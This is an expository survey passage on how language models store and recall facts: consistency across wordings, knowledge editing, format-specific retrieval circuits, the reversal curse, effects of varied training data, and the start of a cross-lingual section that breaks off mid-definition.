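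A model can also answer a question consistently without knowing the answer securely. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When the context included misleading material, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. It fell less for facts where the model also answered related questions well. However, a model that agrees with other speakers' wrong answer may still have the correct one stored, as Qwen3 14B did when it repeated a false capital.

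### Size, newer models and reasoning

Larger models are usually more consistent. The mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.1% for the largest, and on TruthfulQA it fell from 21.9% to 13.7%. Larger models also tended to handle alternative names better, though not in every family. But ul Islam and colleagues found about the same match between short and long answers in all the small models they tested.

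The wording of a question can have more influence on whether a model answers from memory or from context as models get larger. In the Pythia family, the largest shift between wordings was 22.6 points for the smallest model and 89.8 for the largest, possibly because a small model often has no memorised answer to switch to.

Written reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer. It reduced the mismatch rate for Qwen3 32B from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500. On SimpleQA, however, the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, and it also rose for three of the five smaller Qwen3 models. With obscure facts, reasoning may only give the model more chances to arrive at a different guess.

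A low mismatch rate can also be misleading. Qwen2.5 7B had a rate of only 1.8% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 97% of the questions.

GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the TruthfulQA table without reasoning, dates from April 2025. It was a leading model at the time, but it had a large gap between its scores on the original wording (76.3%) and on all wordings (58.5%). Newer models may well be more consistent.

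### Can a model paraphrase for itself?

If a different wording can retrieve a fact, a model might do better by rewording the question before it answers. Faghih and colleagues told seven models to write several paraphrases of each SimpleQA question, then give one final answer. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but most of them also gave more wrong ones. The table shows the change for four models, in percent. The last column leaves out questions the model did not attempt.

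| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 45 → 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 44 → 45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 5 → 5 |

GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 8B mainly became more willing to answer. For every extra correct answer, GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong ones. GPT-4o became more cautious, and a larger share of its attempts were right. GPT-4.1 provides the best evidence that paraphrasing recovered some knowledge, but the gain was only 2.4 points. In the main test, the share of questions GPT-4.1 got right in at least one wording was 10.9 points higher than its accuracy on the original wording.

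Taking a majority vote across the paraphrases did not close that gap either. It left GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA almost unchanged, at 38.4%, and reduced GPT-4o's from 19.8% to 16.3%. A vote helps only when the correct answer is already the most common one. If only one wording in nine produces the correct answer, there is no obvious way to tell which wording that is.

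## Is a fact stored once, or separately for each way of asking?

Researchers have tried to find the weights that produce a model's answers, because the answers alone cannot show whether the model stores a fact once or several times. The first experiments seemed to show that each fact was stored in a specific place in the model.

### The early account of recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embedding of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activation at one layer and token to its value from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage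 points on average. Restoring the activation in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the multi-layer perceptrons, not from attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then described recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J as a sequence of three steps:

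1. Early perceptron layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. After "Iron Man", the activations there point to words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
2. Attention carries the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick out the right attribute. For "Beats Music is owned by", this is "Apple".

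The third step took this form in about 70% of the predictions examined. Other designs may work differently. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early perceptron layers matter most in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

Meng and colleagues used their result to build an editing method called ROME. It treats one perceptron layer as a memory in which a matrix of weights, W, turns a key, k, into a value, v. The key represents the subject and the value represents what the model recalls about it. To make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME finds a value v* that produces this answer, then changes W so that Wk = v* while altering the values for other keys as little as possible.

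A successful edit is poor evidence of where the model had stored the original fact. ROME works well on the statement it targets, which seemed to confirm that the fact was in the layer it edited. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits succeed just as well where tracing does not locate the fact. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

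### Edits that stop short

Changing one fact should change others. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of 5,000 edits to check for such consequences. After an edit that gives the singer Prince a new brother, for example, the model should also:

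- name Prince as a sibling of that brother;
- include the brother when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince;
- give the same answer when the question calls him Prince Rogers Nelson;
- still know who his mother was.

Three popular editing methods, tried on five models, usually changed the stated fact but often failed to change other facts that follow from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt did better than any of them. Later work has not solved the problem. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worst on two-step questions and that performance declines as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the most challenging category.

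These failures do not show that a model has several copies of the edited fact. Its training text probably mentioned Messi's country of residence directly, so the model may have stored that as a separate fact.

Failures on rewordings are more relevant, because the fact stays the same. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME changed the targeted answer in Llama 2 7B 99.9% of the time, but the change carried over to other wordings of the fact only 67.4% of the time. For MEMIT, a related method for making many edits at once, the figures were 76.1% and 54.2%. An extra training step that accounts for the stability of the model's activations raised the carry-over to 75.8% for ROME and 69.2% for MEMIT, but did slightly more damage to unrelated facts.

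### Do all formats acquire a fact together?

Elhelo and colleagues approached the question without editing anything. They reasoned that if every format draws on one record, a model that learns a fact should be able to use it at once in every format it can already handle. They call this co-emergence, and write the prediction as:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t))

E(f, t) is the point in training at which the model first reliably retrieves fact f in format t, and E(f, t̄) is the first point at which it does so in any other format. E(·, t) is the point at which it becomes competent at format t, which the researchers define as retrieving at least 25% of the facts in that format. Suppose a model becomes competent at open questions at step 85,000 and first fills in the blank for France's capital at step 200,000. It should then also answer an open question about France's capital by step 200,000.

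They tested this on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, using 105 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during training. A fact counted as retrieved when the probability of the right answer, averaged over ten wordings and corrected for guessing, exceeded 0.6. The last column of the table shows how often a fact appeared in each format by the predicted point.

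| Format | Example | Model competent from | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | "The capital city of France is" | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in a blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Choose the right option | The same question with four cities | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
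| Choose the wrong option | "What is NOT the capital city of France?" with two cities | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | Last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

Overall, the prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In the larger OLMo-3.1 32B, it failed for 50.3%. Thresholds looser and stricter than 0.6 gave failure rates from 33.5% to 50.9%.

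Part of this could happen with a single record. Many people can pick out the capital of Kazakhstan from a list but can't recall it unaided, and we wouldn't conclude that they have two memories of it. Similarly, when the model first retrieved a fact by choosing between options, the fact appeared on time in the other formats (excluding true-or-false questions) only 3–42% of the time, compared with 40–90% when the model first produced the answer itself. Elhelo and colleagues agree that choosing probably requires less knowledge. But many facts appeared late even among the formats that require the model to produce an answer.

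### A statistical test for interaction

A second test allows for some formats being harder than others. It breaks down the log-probability of the right answer, y, for each fact f, format t and wording p:

y = μ + α_f + β_t + γ_ft + ε_ftp

Here μ is the overall average, α_f is how well the model knows the fact, β_t is how easy the format is, and ε_ftp is the variation between wordings. The interaction term, γ_ft, measures whether a fact does unusually well or badly in a given format. Elhelo and colleagues expect it to be zero if there is a single record and the formats differ only in difficulty.

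The test rejected this at every stage of training. In the final 7B model, the interaction between fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation, compared with 35% for the fact and 3% for the format. Differences between wordings within a format accounted for 39%, so rephrasing a question mattered more than this interaction.

The interaction is statistically significant, but a single record could also produce such an interaction. Suppose an easy format gives two facts probabilities of 99% and 98%, and a hard format gives them 90% and 30%. The second fact is stored more weakly, but this makes little difference in the easy format, where both probabilities are close to the maximum. The formula counts the difference between the 1-point gap and the 60-point gap as an interaction. The behavioural tests therefore rule out a shared record whose strength simply adds to the ease of the format, but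 not every kind of shared record.

### Removing a fact from one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each answer in OLMo-2 7B and 13B and in Gemma-2 9B and 27B. They dropped sentence continuation, which does not suit chat models, and added two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark.

For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, which is a list of switches for all the model's attention heads and the neurons in its perceptron layers. Each switch began as an adjustable number that the program rounded to on or off. Over 2,500 training steps, the program searched for a small set of components that met three conditions:

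- **Necessity:** switching the components off reduces the model to guessing. It no longer answers "Paris" to the open question about France.
- **Sufficiency:** the components can restore the answer. The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, copy in the components' activations from a normal run, and check whether the model answers "Paris" again.
- **Specificity:** neither intervention affects France's capital in other formats, or other capitals in the same format.

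The search succeeded for all the models and relations. The table gives the ranges for two cases, measured on wordings not used in the search.

| | OLMo-2 7B, official languages | Gemma-2 27B, capitals and languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the target | 29–89% | 10–93% |
| Largest change elsewhere | 8% | 2% |
| Lost accuracy restored by copying | 69–102% | 49–100% |

The separation was not always complete. In Gemma-2 27B, copying the components used to fill in a blank also restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about languages.

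The researchers gave each format an entanglement score, where 0 means that removing a fact from that format destroys the answer and affects nothing else. The average was 0.21 for formats where the model chooses or judges an answer and 0.11 for formats where it produces one. True-or-false questions scored highest, at 0.25. But the score also rises when a mask fails to remove its target, so a high score does not always mean that two formats share components.

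### Why written reasoning helps

If different formats use different components, a model that reasons in writing before it answers could draw on several of them. It could answer a multiple-choice question by first writing "The capital of France is Paris" and then picking the matching option. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by switching off the components they had found and letting the model reason first.

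When Gemma-2 9B reasoned before answering questions about landmarks, it depended less on the components for the question's format and more on those for other formats. Switching off the components for the question's own format reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging components from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, and by 11–31% when it reasoned first.

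This plausibly explains how reasoning recovers a fact that a direct question misses. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a longer answer gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake. The models also knew these facts well in every format. With obscure facts, there may be nothing to recover, which would fit the SimpleQA results, where reasoning made most Qwen3 models less consistent.

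### Separate copies or separate routes?

The components that Elhelo and colleagues removed could be ones the model uses to retrieve a fact when asked in a particular format, while the fact itself is stored once and shared across formats. Similarly, removing a book's card from a library's subject catalogue hides the book from readers who use that catalogue, but the book is still on the shelf.

The controls show that the components are specific to one fact in one format. Removing them did not damage every fact in that format, so they are not a route that serves the whole format. It also did not damage the fact in every format, so they are not the shared record. Elhelo and colleagues argue that a route this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it a route or a store makes no difference.

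That last step isn't justified, because a route to a fact may be separate from the record of it, just as a catalogue card identifies a book without containing its text. The sufficiency test doesn't distinguish a route from a record, because restoring a route would let the rest of the model find the record and produce the answer. The difference matters to anyone correcting a fact, because one edit could change the answer for every format only if the formats share a record.

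*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the route to a fact can be distinct from its content. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 3B which continent a country was in. After excluding the part of the activations that tracked the continent, they identified a signal for the country named in the question. Reversing this signal in layer 32 of 36 weakened the right answer and moved a later layer's activations towards the other country's continent. The model came to prefer the wrong continent in 15 of 96 questions.

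The mask search was also biased against finding a shared record, because it penalised any mask that affected the same fact in other formats. Elhelo and colleagues initially forced the masks for different formats to use different components. When they dropped that rule, the masks still had an average overlap of only 0.05 for neurons, which is what two sets of 100 neurons would have if they shared about ten. Random sets from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004. But the penalty for affecting other formats was still in place, so the low overlap does not show that little is shared.

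Even if two masks share no components, they may not correspond to two copies of a fact. A mechanism with many essential parts stops working when any of them is missing, so different masks could cover different parts of the same mechanism. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many such masks exist, and suggest looking for a second one within the same format. If that search often succeeded, the separation between formats would be less surprising. It would be more informative to optimise a single mask to remove France's capital from every format while sparing other facts about France and other capitals. If that mask covered a small set of components, and changing them replaced "Paris" with the same new city in every format, that would be strong evidence of a shared record.

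### Parts that formats seem to share

Different questions about the same person or thing appear to use some of the same neurons at the beginning of recall. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5 7B for single neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. For 99% of the 200 names tested, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of Barack Obama's neuron and tripling its strength cut the model's recall score for facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The method had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 names.

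In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the neuron for the original name. The right answer was then among the model's five most probable tokens for 63.3% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 1.8% when they used a neuron for a different name. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several languages also shared one. The effects were weaker in the other models they tried.

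A neuron like this affects many facts, so Elhelo's search would have missed it. The model can use the neuron to identify Obama across different questions, but the neuron is not a shared record of each fact about him.

Activations for different formats also seem to converge towards the model's last layers. Shi and colleagues studied how activations for the same fact changed in 16 models when the wording, format, context or language changed. Between 93% and 96% of the change was a shift common to all facts, which a single transformation could remove. They also copied activations from the original question into an altered one, at the last token before the answer. In the final quarter of the layers, this restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the activations came from a different fact of the same kind. But by then the activations may represent little more than the word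 the model is about to write.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that different ways of asking share something more general than a particular word. In three small models, they measured how the activations differed between continents when the answer had to be a noun, such as "Africa" or "Asia". They then added this difference to the activations for questions that required an adjective. This worked in all three models, moving the answer about Kenya from "African" towards "Asian". When the answer had to be an invented code, such as "dax" for Africa, it worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use correctly.

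A model can also have a format-independent representation but produce its answers mostly from other signals. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied relations such as "is the opposite of" in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The signals that contributed most to the answers were almost unrelated between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but a largely separate group of attention heads represented the relation similarly in both. The researchers took each kind of signal from multiple-choice prompts and used it to push Llama 3.1 70B towards the opposite of "salty" in an open-ended prompt. The signals that contributed most to the answers mainly made an opening bracket more likely, by 53 percentage points, while the format-independent signals raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

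The evidence therefore best supports partial overlap. A model may recognise a subject in the same way for every question format, use partly different components to retrieve a fact about it, and represent the result in a form that related answers share. No experiment has yet followed one fact through all these stages in one model, so how much is shared is unknown.

### Consequences for editing and deletion

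A developer who tests an edit with only one kind of question can miss failures on other kinds, whether the separate components are copies of the fact or routes to it. The risk is greater in unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, often because it is dangerous. A model that no longer answers an open question about a toxin might still pick the right answer from a list or recover it by reasoning in writing. Tests of unlearning therefore need to include several question formats, alternative names, two-step questions and written reasoning.

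The masks are not yet a practical way to delete facts. Training them took about five hours of processor time per fact, and Elhelo and colleagues tested them only on well-known facts that fit into triples. Even with all the known masks for a fact removed, the model might still recall it in an untested format.

Putting the new fact in the prompt is still a sensible alternative for corrections, since it did best in Cohen and colleagues' tests. It does not work for deletion, because the old fact stays in the weights and anyone who controls the prompt can leave the correction out.

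Elhelo and colleagues suggest that training models with written reasoning might lead them to store facts in a way that works for every format. They leave open whether the separate storage comes from the formats each fact appears in during training.

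## What kind of training makes a memorised fact usable in new wordings?

Researchers test how the wording of the training text affects a model's use of a fact by inventing people and facts and writing every statement the model will see about them. They train the model on those statements, then ask questions that weren't in the training text, so a correct answer can't be a remembered reply.

### Invented biographies

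Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, with one sentence each for birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on only these biographies. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

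When each person had only one biography, the model learned the text almost perfectly and also learned the answers it had practised. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people whose answers it had not practised. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. Results improved when each person had several versions of the same biography.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers (%) |
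|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in a fixed order | 41 |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. In the fixed order, the sentence about the employer always came after four others, so the training text only required the model to get this probability right:

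p(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, subject)

A question about the employer supplies only the name, so the model needs this one instead:

p(employer | name)

A model can learn to recall a fact when given all the text that preceded it in training, yet fail to recall it from the person's name alone. The model correctly answered 33% of questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the training text. It did far worse on the other attributes.

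Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions, the probe was nearly 100% accurate as soon as the model had read the person's name. Varied training had linked the facts to the person's name, which is also where experiments on GPT-type models found the early steps of recall.

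### Mixing questions with statements

Putting the practice questions into the training text from the start also raised accuracy on the other half of the people, to 86.6% with one fixed biography per person. The model learned the answers to the practice questions before it learned the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test.

In 2026, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues made the same comparison in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, using Llama 3.2 3B, an open model that had already had its general training. They used one biography for each of 10,000 invented people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about people whose questions the model had not practised, with attributes listed in the order they appear in the biography.

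| Attribute | Biographies first, questions later | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| All | 35.9 | 74.7 |

Both models still completed at least 97% of the biographical facts correctly, so forgetting does not explain the difference. The model trained in two stages was less accurate when more text came before the attribute. Blood type was an exception, probably because there are so few blood types to guess from.

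Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's activations for biographies and questions. In the two-stage model, a probe trained on questions about jobs performed very differently on full biographies. The difference shrank to less than 10 percentage points when they cut each biography to the sentence about the job. The change from statement to question therefore seems to have mattered less than the long text before the fact.

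### The reversal curse

Shuffling sentences leaves the order within each sentence unchanged, and that order matters too. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order, and then asked questions in both orders.

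| Order in training | Correct, same order (%) | Correct, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on sentences that put a name before its description, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

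A similar asymmetry appears in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence of the curse, because the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and a celebrity's parent may appear in far less of it than the celebrity does.

If the prompt says who directed a film, a model can answer questions about it in either direction. The model can therefore reverse a fact it is given in the prompt, but training it on a statement in one order does not make the fact available in the other.

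The usual summary is that a model trained on "A is B" fails on "B is A", but a fair test has to use the correct inverse relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names does not always give a valid inference. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies that Bob's wife is Alice, not that Bob's husband is Alice. Berglund and colleagues made their reversals valid by choosing descriptions that fit only one person.

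### Causes and remedies

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces part of the problem to the training objective. Next-word prediction on "A is B" trains a model to predict B from A, but never A from B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Their training data stated many invented facts in both directions, so that the model could learn that the relations were reversible. It stated the other facts in only one direction. After ordinary next-word training, the model still scored close to 0% on questions that reversed these one-direction facts. The researchers then tried BERT-style training, in which the model fills in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. They also trained an ordinary next-word model on each sentence with blanks in it, followed by the complete sentence. The table shows the percentage of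 reversed questions that the model answered correctly after each kind of training.

| Invented facts | BERT-style | Blanks, then full sentence | Either method, never hiding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column shows that both methods failed completely unless the model sometimes had to work out A from the rest of the sentence. They seem to succeed by giving it practice in the missing direction, rather than by teaching it to infer the reverse of whatever it reads.

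The successful models also showed little sign of storing each fact as a single record. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and probing revealed no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models store two separate entries for each fact, although their probe could detect only linear relationships.

Other remedies change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more web text alone will not solve the problem because, under Zipf's law, a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so some facts will always appear in only one order in the training text.

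In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that ordinary next-word models can't overcome the reversal curse. After training on modified data, a one-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

Models often generalise better from facts in a prompt than from facts in fine-tuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) had a model draw conclusions from facts in its context, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation. They also found cases where ordinary fine-tuning was enough for a model to reverse a fact, when the fact belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge.

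### Repeating a fact or varying it

Answering a reworded question is only one way to use a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on one invented fact at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on the same statement repeated in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge. They then asked the models five types of question.

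| Type | Example | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does it do below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, it would melt |
| Counterfactual | Unlike ordinary metals, what does it do when it cools? | It melts |

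Strict grading required the answer in the last column. Lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact without resolving the question, such as answering the question about the vessel by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Lenient accuracy was 26–28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, but only 3–4 points higher after training on varied examples.

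The difference came from the application, composition and counterfactual questions. Models trained by repetition did well on recall and paraphrase, but on the other three types they often stated the fact and failed to use it. Training for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve the results.

Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have prepared the model for the harder questions. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran a version with 24 different rewordings and recall questions but no worked applications. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, which is good evidence that variety itself helps. However, repetition also changed the weights more in the main experiment, and this could have caused some of the damage.

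Varied training also protected earlier facts. After learning 20 facts in sequence, models trained by repetition answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. Retention depended on how the model learned the later facts, regardless of how it had learned the original one. After ten more facts, accuracy on the original was 44–48% if the later training was varied and 8–9% if it was repetitive.

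The models still partly retained the lost facts. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, the original statement typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. For example, a model asked about Zorvathine might describe something it had learned more recently, while still assigning the sentence about Zorvathine a much higher probability than before training on it.

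Varied examples help with rules as well as facts. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, trained a small Qwen model to identify which actions were allowed in invented worlds. Increasing the number of distinct examples from 50 to 1,600 raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 61.8%, with the number of training steps held fixed. But adding more types of action made the task harder.

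### Rote learning that generalises

Repetition can still be a useful first stage. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) had models memorise invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. Finally, they tested the models on the remaining pairs and on new wordings.

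After memorisation alone, Qwen2.5 1.5B correctly answered 36% of the test questions across five relations. It reached 76% after one further pass through 50 pairs per relation, using a single question wording. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially. The researchers also varied the amount of rote learning for one relation, which links books to authors.

| Passes in the rote stage | Pairs used in the question stage | Accuracy on new wordings (%) |
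|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 35 |
| 6 | 50 | 89 |
| 10 | 50 | 98 |
| 20 | 50 | 98 |
| 20 | 1 | 76 |

The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. Even so, more memorisation led to better generalisation, and a single example could teach the model what [X] meant.

The memorised text was very different from Allen-Zhu and Li's, which may explain why the results look opposite. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", the model has to predict the answer from the name and the relation alone, without a long biography as context, just as it does when answering a question. The [X] token also mattered, since models trained on bare pairs of names did not generalise.

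Rote learning helped less with new inferences. After the researchers taught the model to reverse some of the mother–child pairs, its accuracy on the other reversals rose from 0 to 26%. Its accuracy on questions that combined two facts was 14% without prior memorisation and 36% after 20 passes. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored 100% on the reversals and 95% on the two-fact questions.

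### Rules and exceptions in one network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows mathematically that a network can memorise and generalise at the same time. English speakers do both when they use the past tense, since they need the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and have to remember "went". Researchers have traditionally treated memorisation as a threat to generalisation, because a network that fits every oddity in its training data may miss the pattern.

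In this model, each training example is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden rule sets most of the labels. The rest, a fraction ε, are random and stand for facts that no rule could predict. The network has to reproduce those random labels and apply the rule to new examples.

A simple linear network can't do both well. If it learned the rule exactly, it would get about half of the random labels wrong, and adjusting it to fit them would spoil the rule. A network with more capacity can avoid this conflict. In the simplest version, it makes predictions by comparing an input with the training examples, using this measure of similarity:

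K = aρ + bρ²

Here ρ is close to 0 for two unrelated inputs and 1 for an input compared with itself. If each input has 10,000 numbers, ρ for two different inputs is typically about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The ρ term lets the network apply a pattern to new inputs. The ρ² term has almost no effect unless the network was trained on that same input, so it can store an exception without disrupting other predictions.

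The best balance between the two terms depends on the proportion of exceptions. For networks trained to minimise squared error, it is:

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This gives about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 when half are. At this balance, the network reproduces every random label and applies the rule as well as any network of this type can. In one case with 10% random labels, the lowest error a network of this type could reach on the rule was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

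Farné and colleagues also tested networks on real photographs, labelling cats and dogs correctly and 1,228 cars at random. A network with fixed random features failed to memorise many of the car labels at the setting that best distinguished cats from dogs in new photographs. A four-layer network that learned its own features memorised all the car labels at its best setting.

So a language model that has memorised who dubs Brad Pitt need not be worse at grammar or arithmetic. But the theory covers each exception only on the exact input seen in training, so it does not explain how a stored fact becomes usable in a new wording. Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because its models first memorised arbitrary pairs and then learned a general way of asking about them.

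### From small models to large ones

The 9.7% result is a poor guide to how well a commercial chatbot can use a fact that its training data states in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had no knowledge beyond the biographies. When they gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the model also became better at answering questions about the others. Web text describes many people in many wordings, so a model trained on it may be able to use a fact that appears in only one. Llama's 35.9% after two-stage training also suggests this, although Zhang and colleagues used a tenth as many people and a larger model.

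A remedy that works in one setting may not work in another. Models with BERT-style training did well on reversed questions in Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that a BERT-like model could not extract most facts whose answers had several words, even after varied training. Most of O'Neill and colleagues' facts contradicted what the models had already learned, which can change the effects of fine-tuning. Twenty varied updates also reduced their model's average score on general tests from 81.0% to 62.3%.

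The finding that models struggle with reversed questions has held up better than some of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later paper in the same series, report that models almost never identify a person from an attribute, even when they have stored the facts perfectly, and describe related weaknesses in GPT-4. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models, including two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test. These two still often failed to recall facts, especially when the fact was obscure or the question reversed, but reasoning before answering recovered a substantial share of the facts they had missed.

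## Does a fact learned in one language reach the others?

Translating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does, because it replaces nearly every word and sometimes the alphabet. Cross-lingual transfer (answering in one language using knowledge learned in another) is therefore a demanding test of whether a model stores facts independently of wording.

It is hard to observe whether a fact transfers between languages, because a model that correctly gives Princeton as the place of Einstein's death in both English and Persian may have learned the fact separately from text in each language.

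### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Goldman and colleagues chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages and had a language model write a question about each. People then checked that each question would make sense in translation. A Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor", for example, had to specify the Israeli version. The dataset, ECLeKTic, has 384 questions, each in all twelve languages. A question's source language is the language of its Wikipedia article.

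ECLeKTic has two scores. Both count pairs, each consisting of a question and one of the languages:

overall = pairs right in that language and in the source language / all pairs

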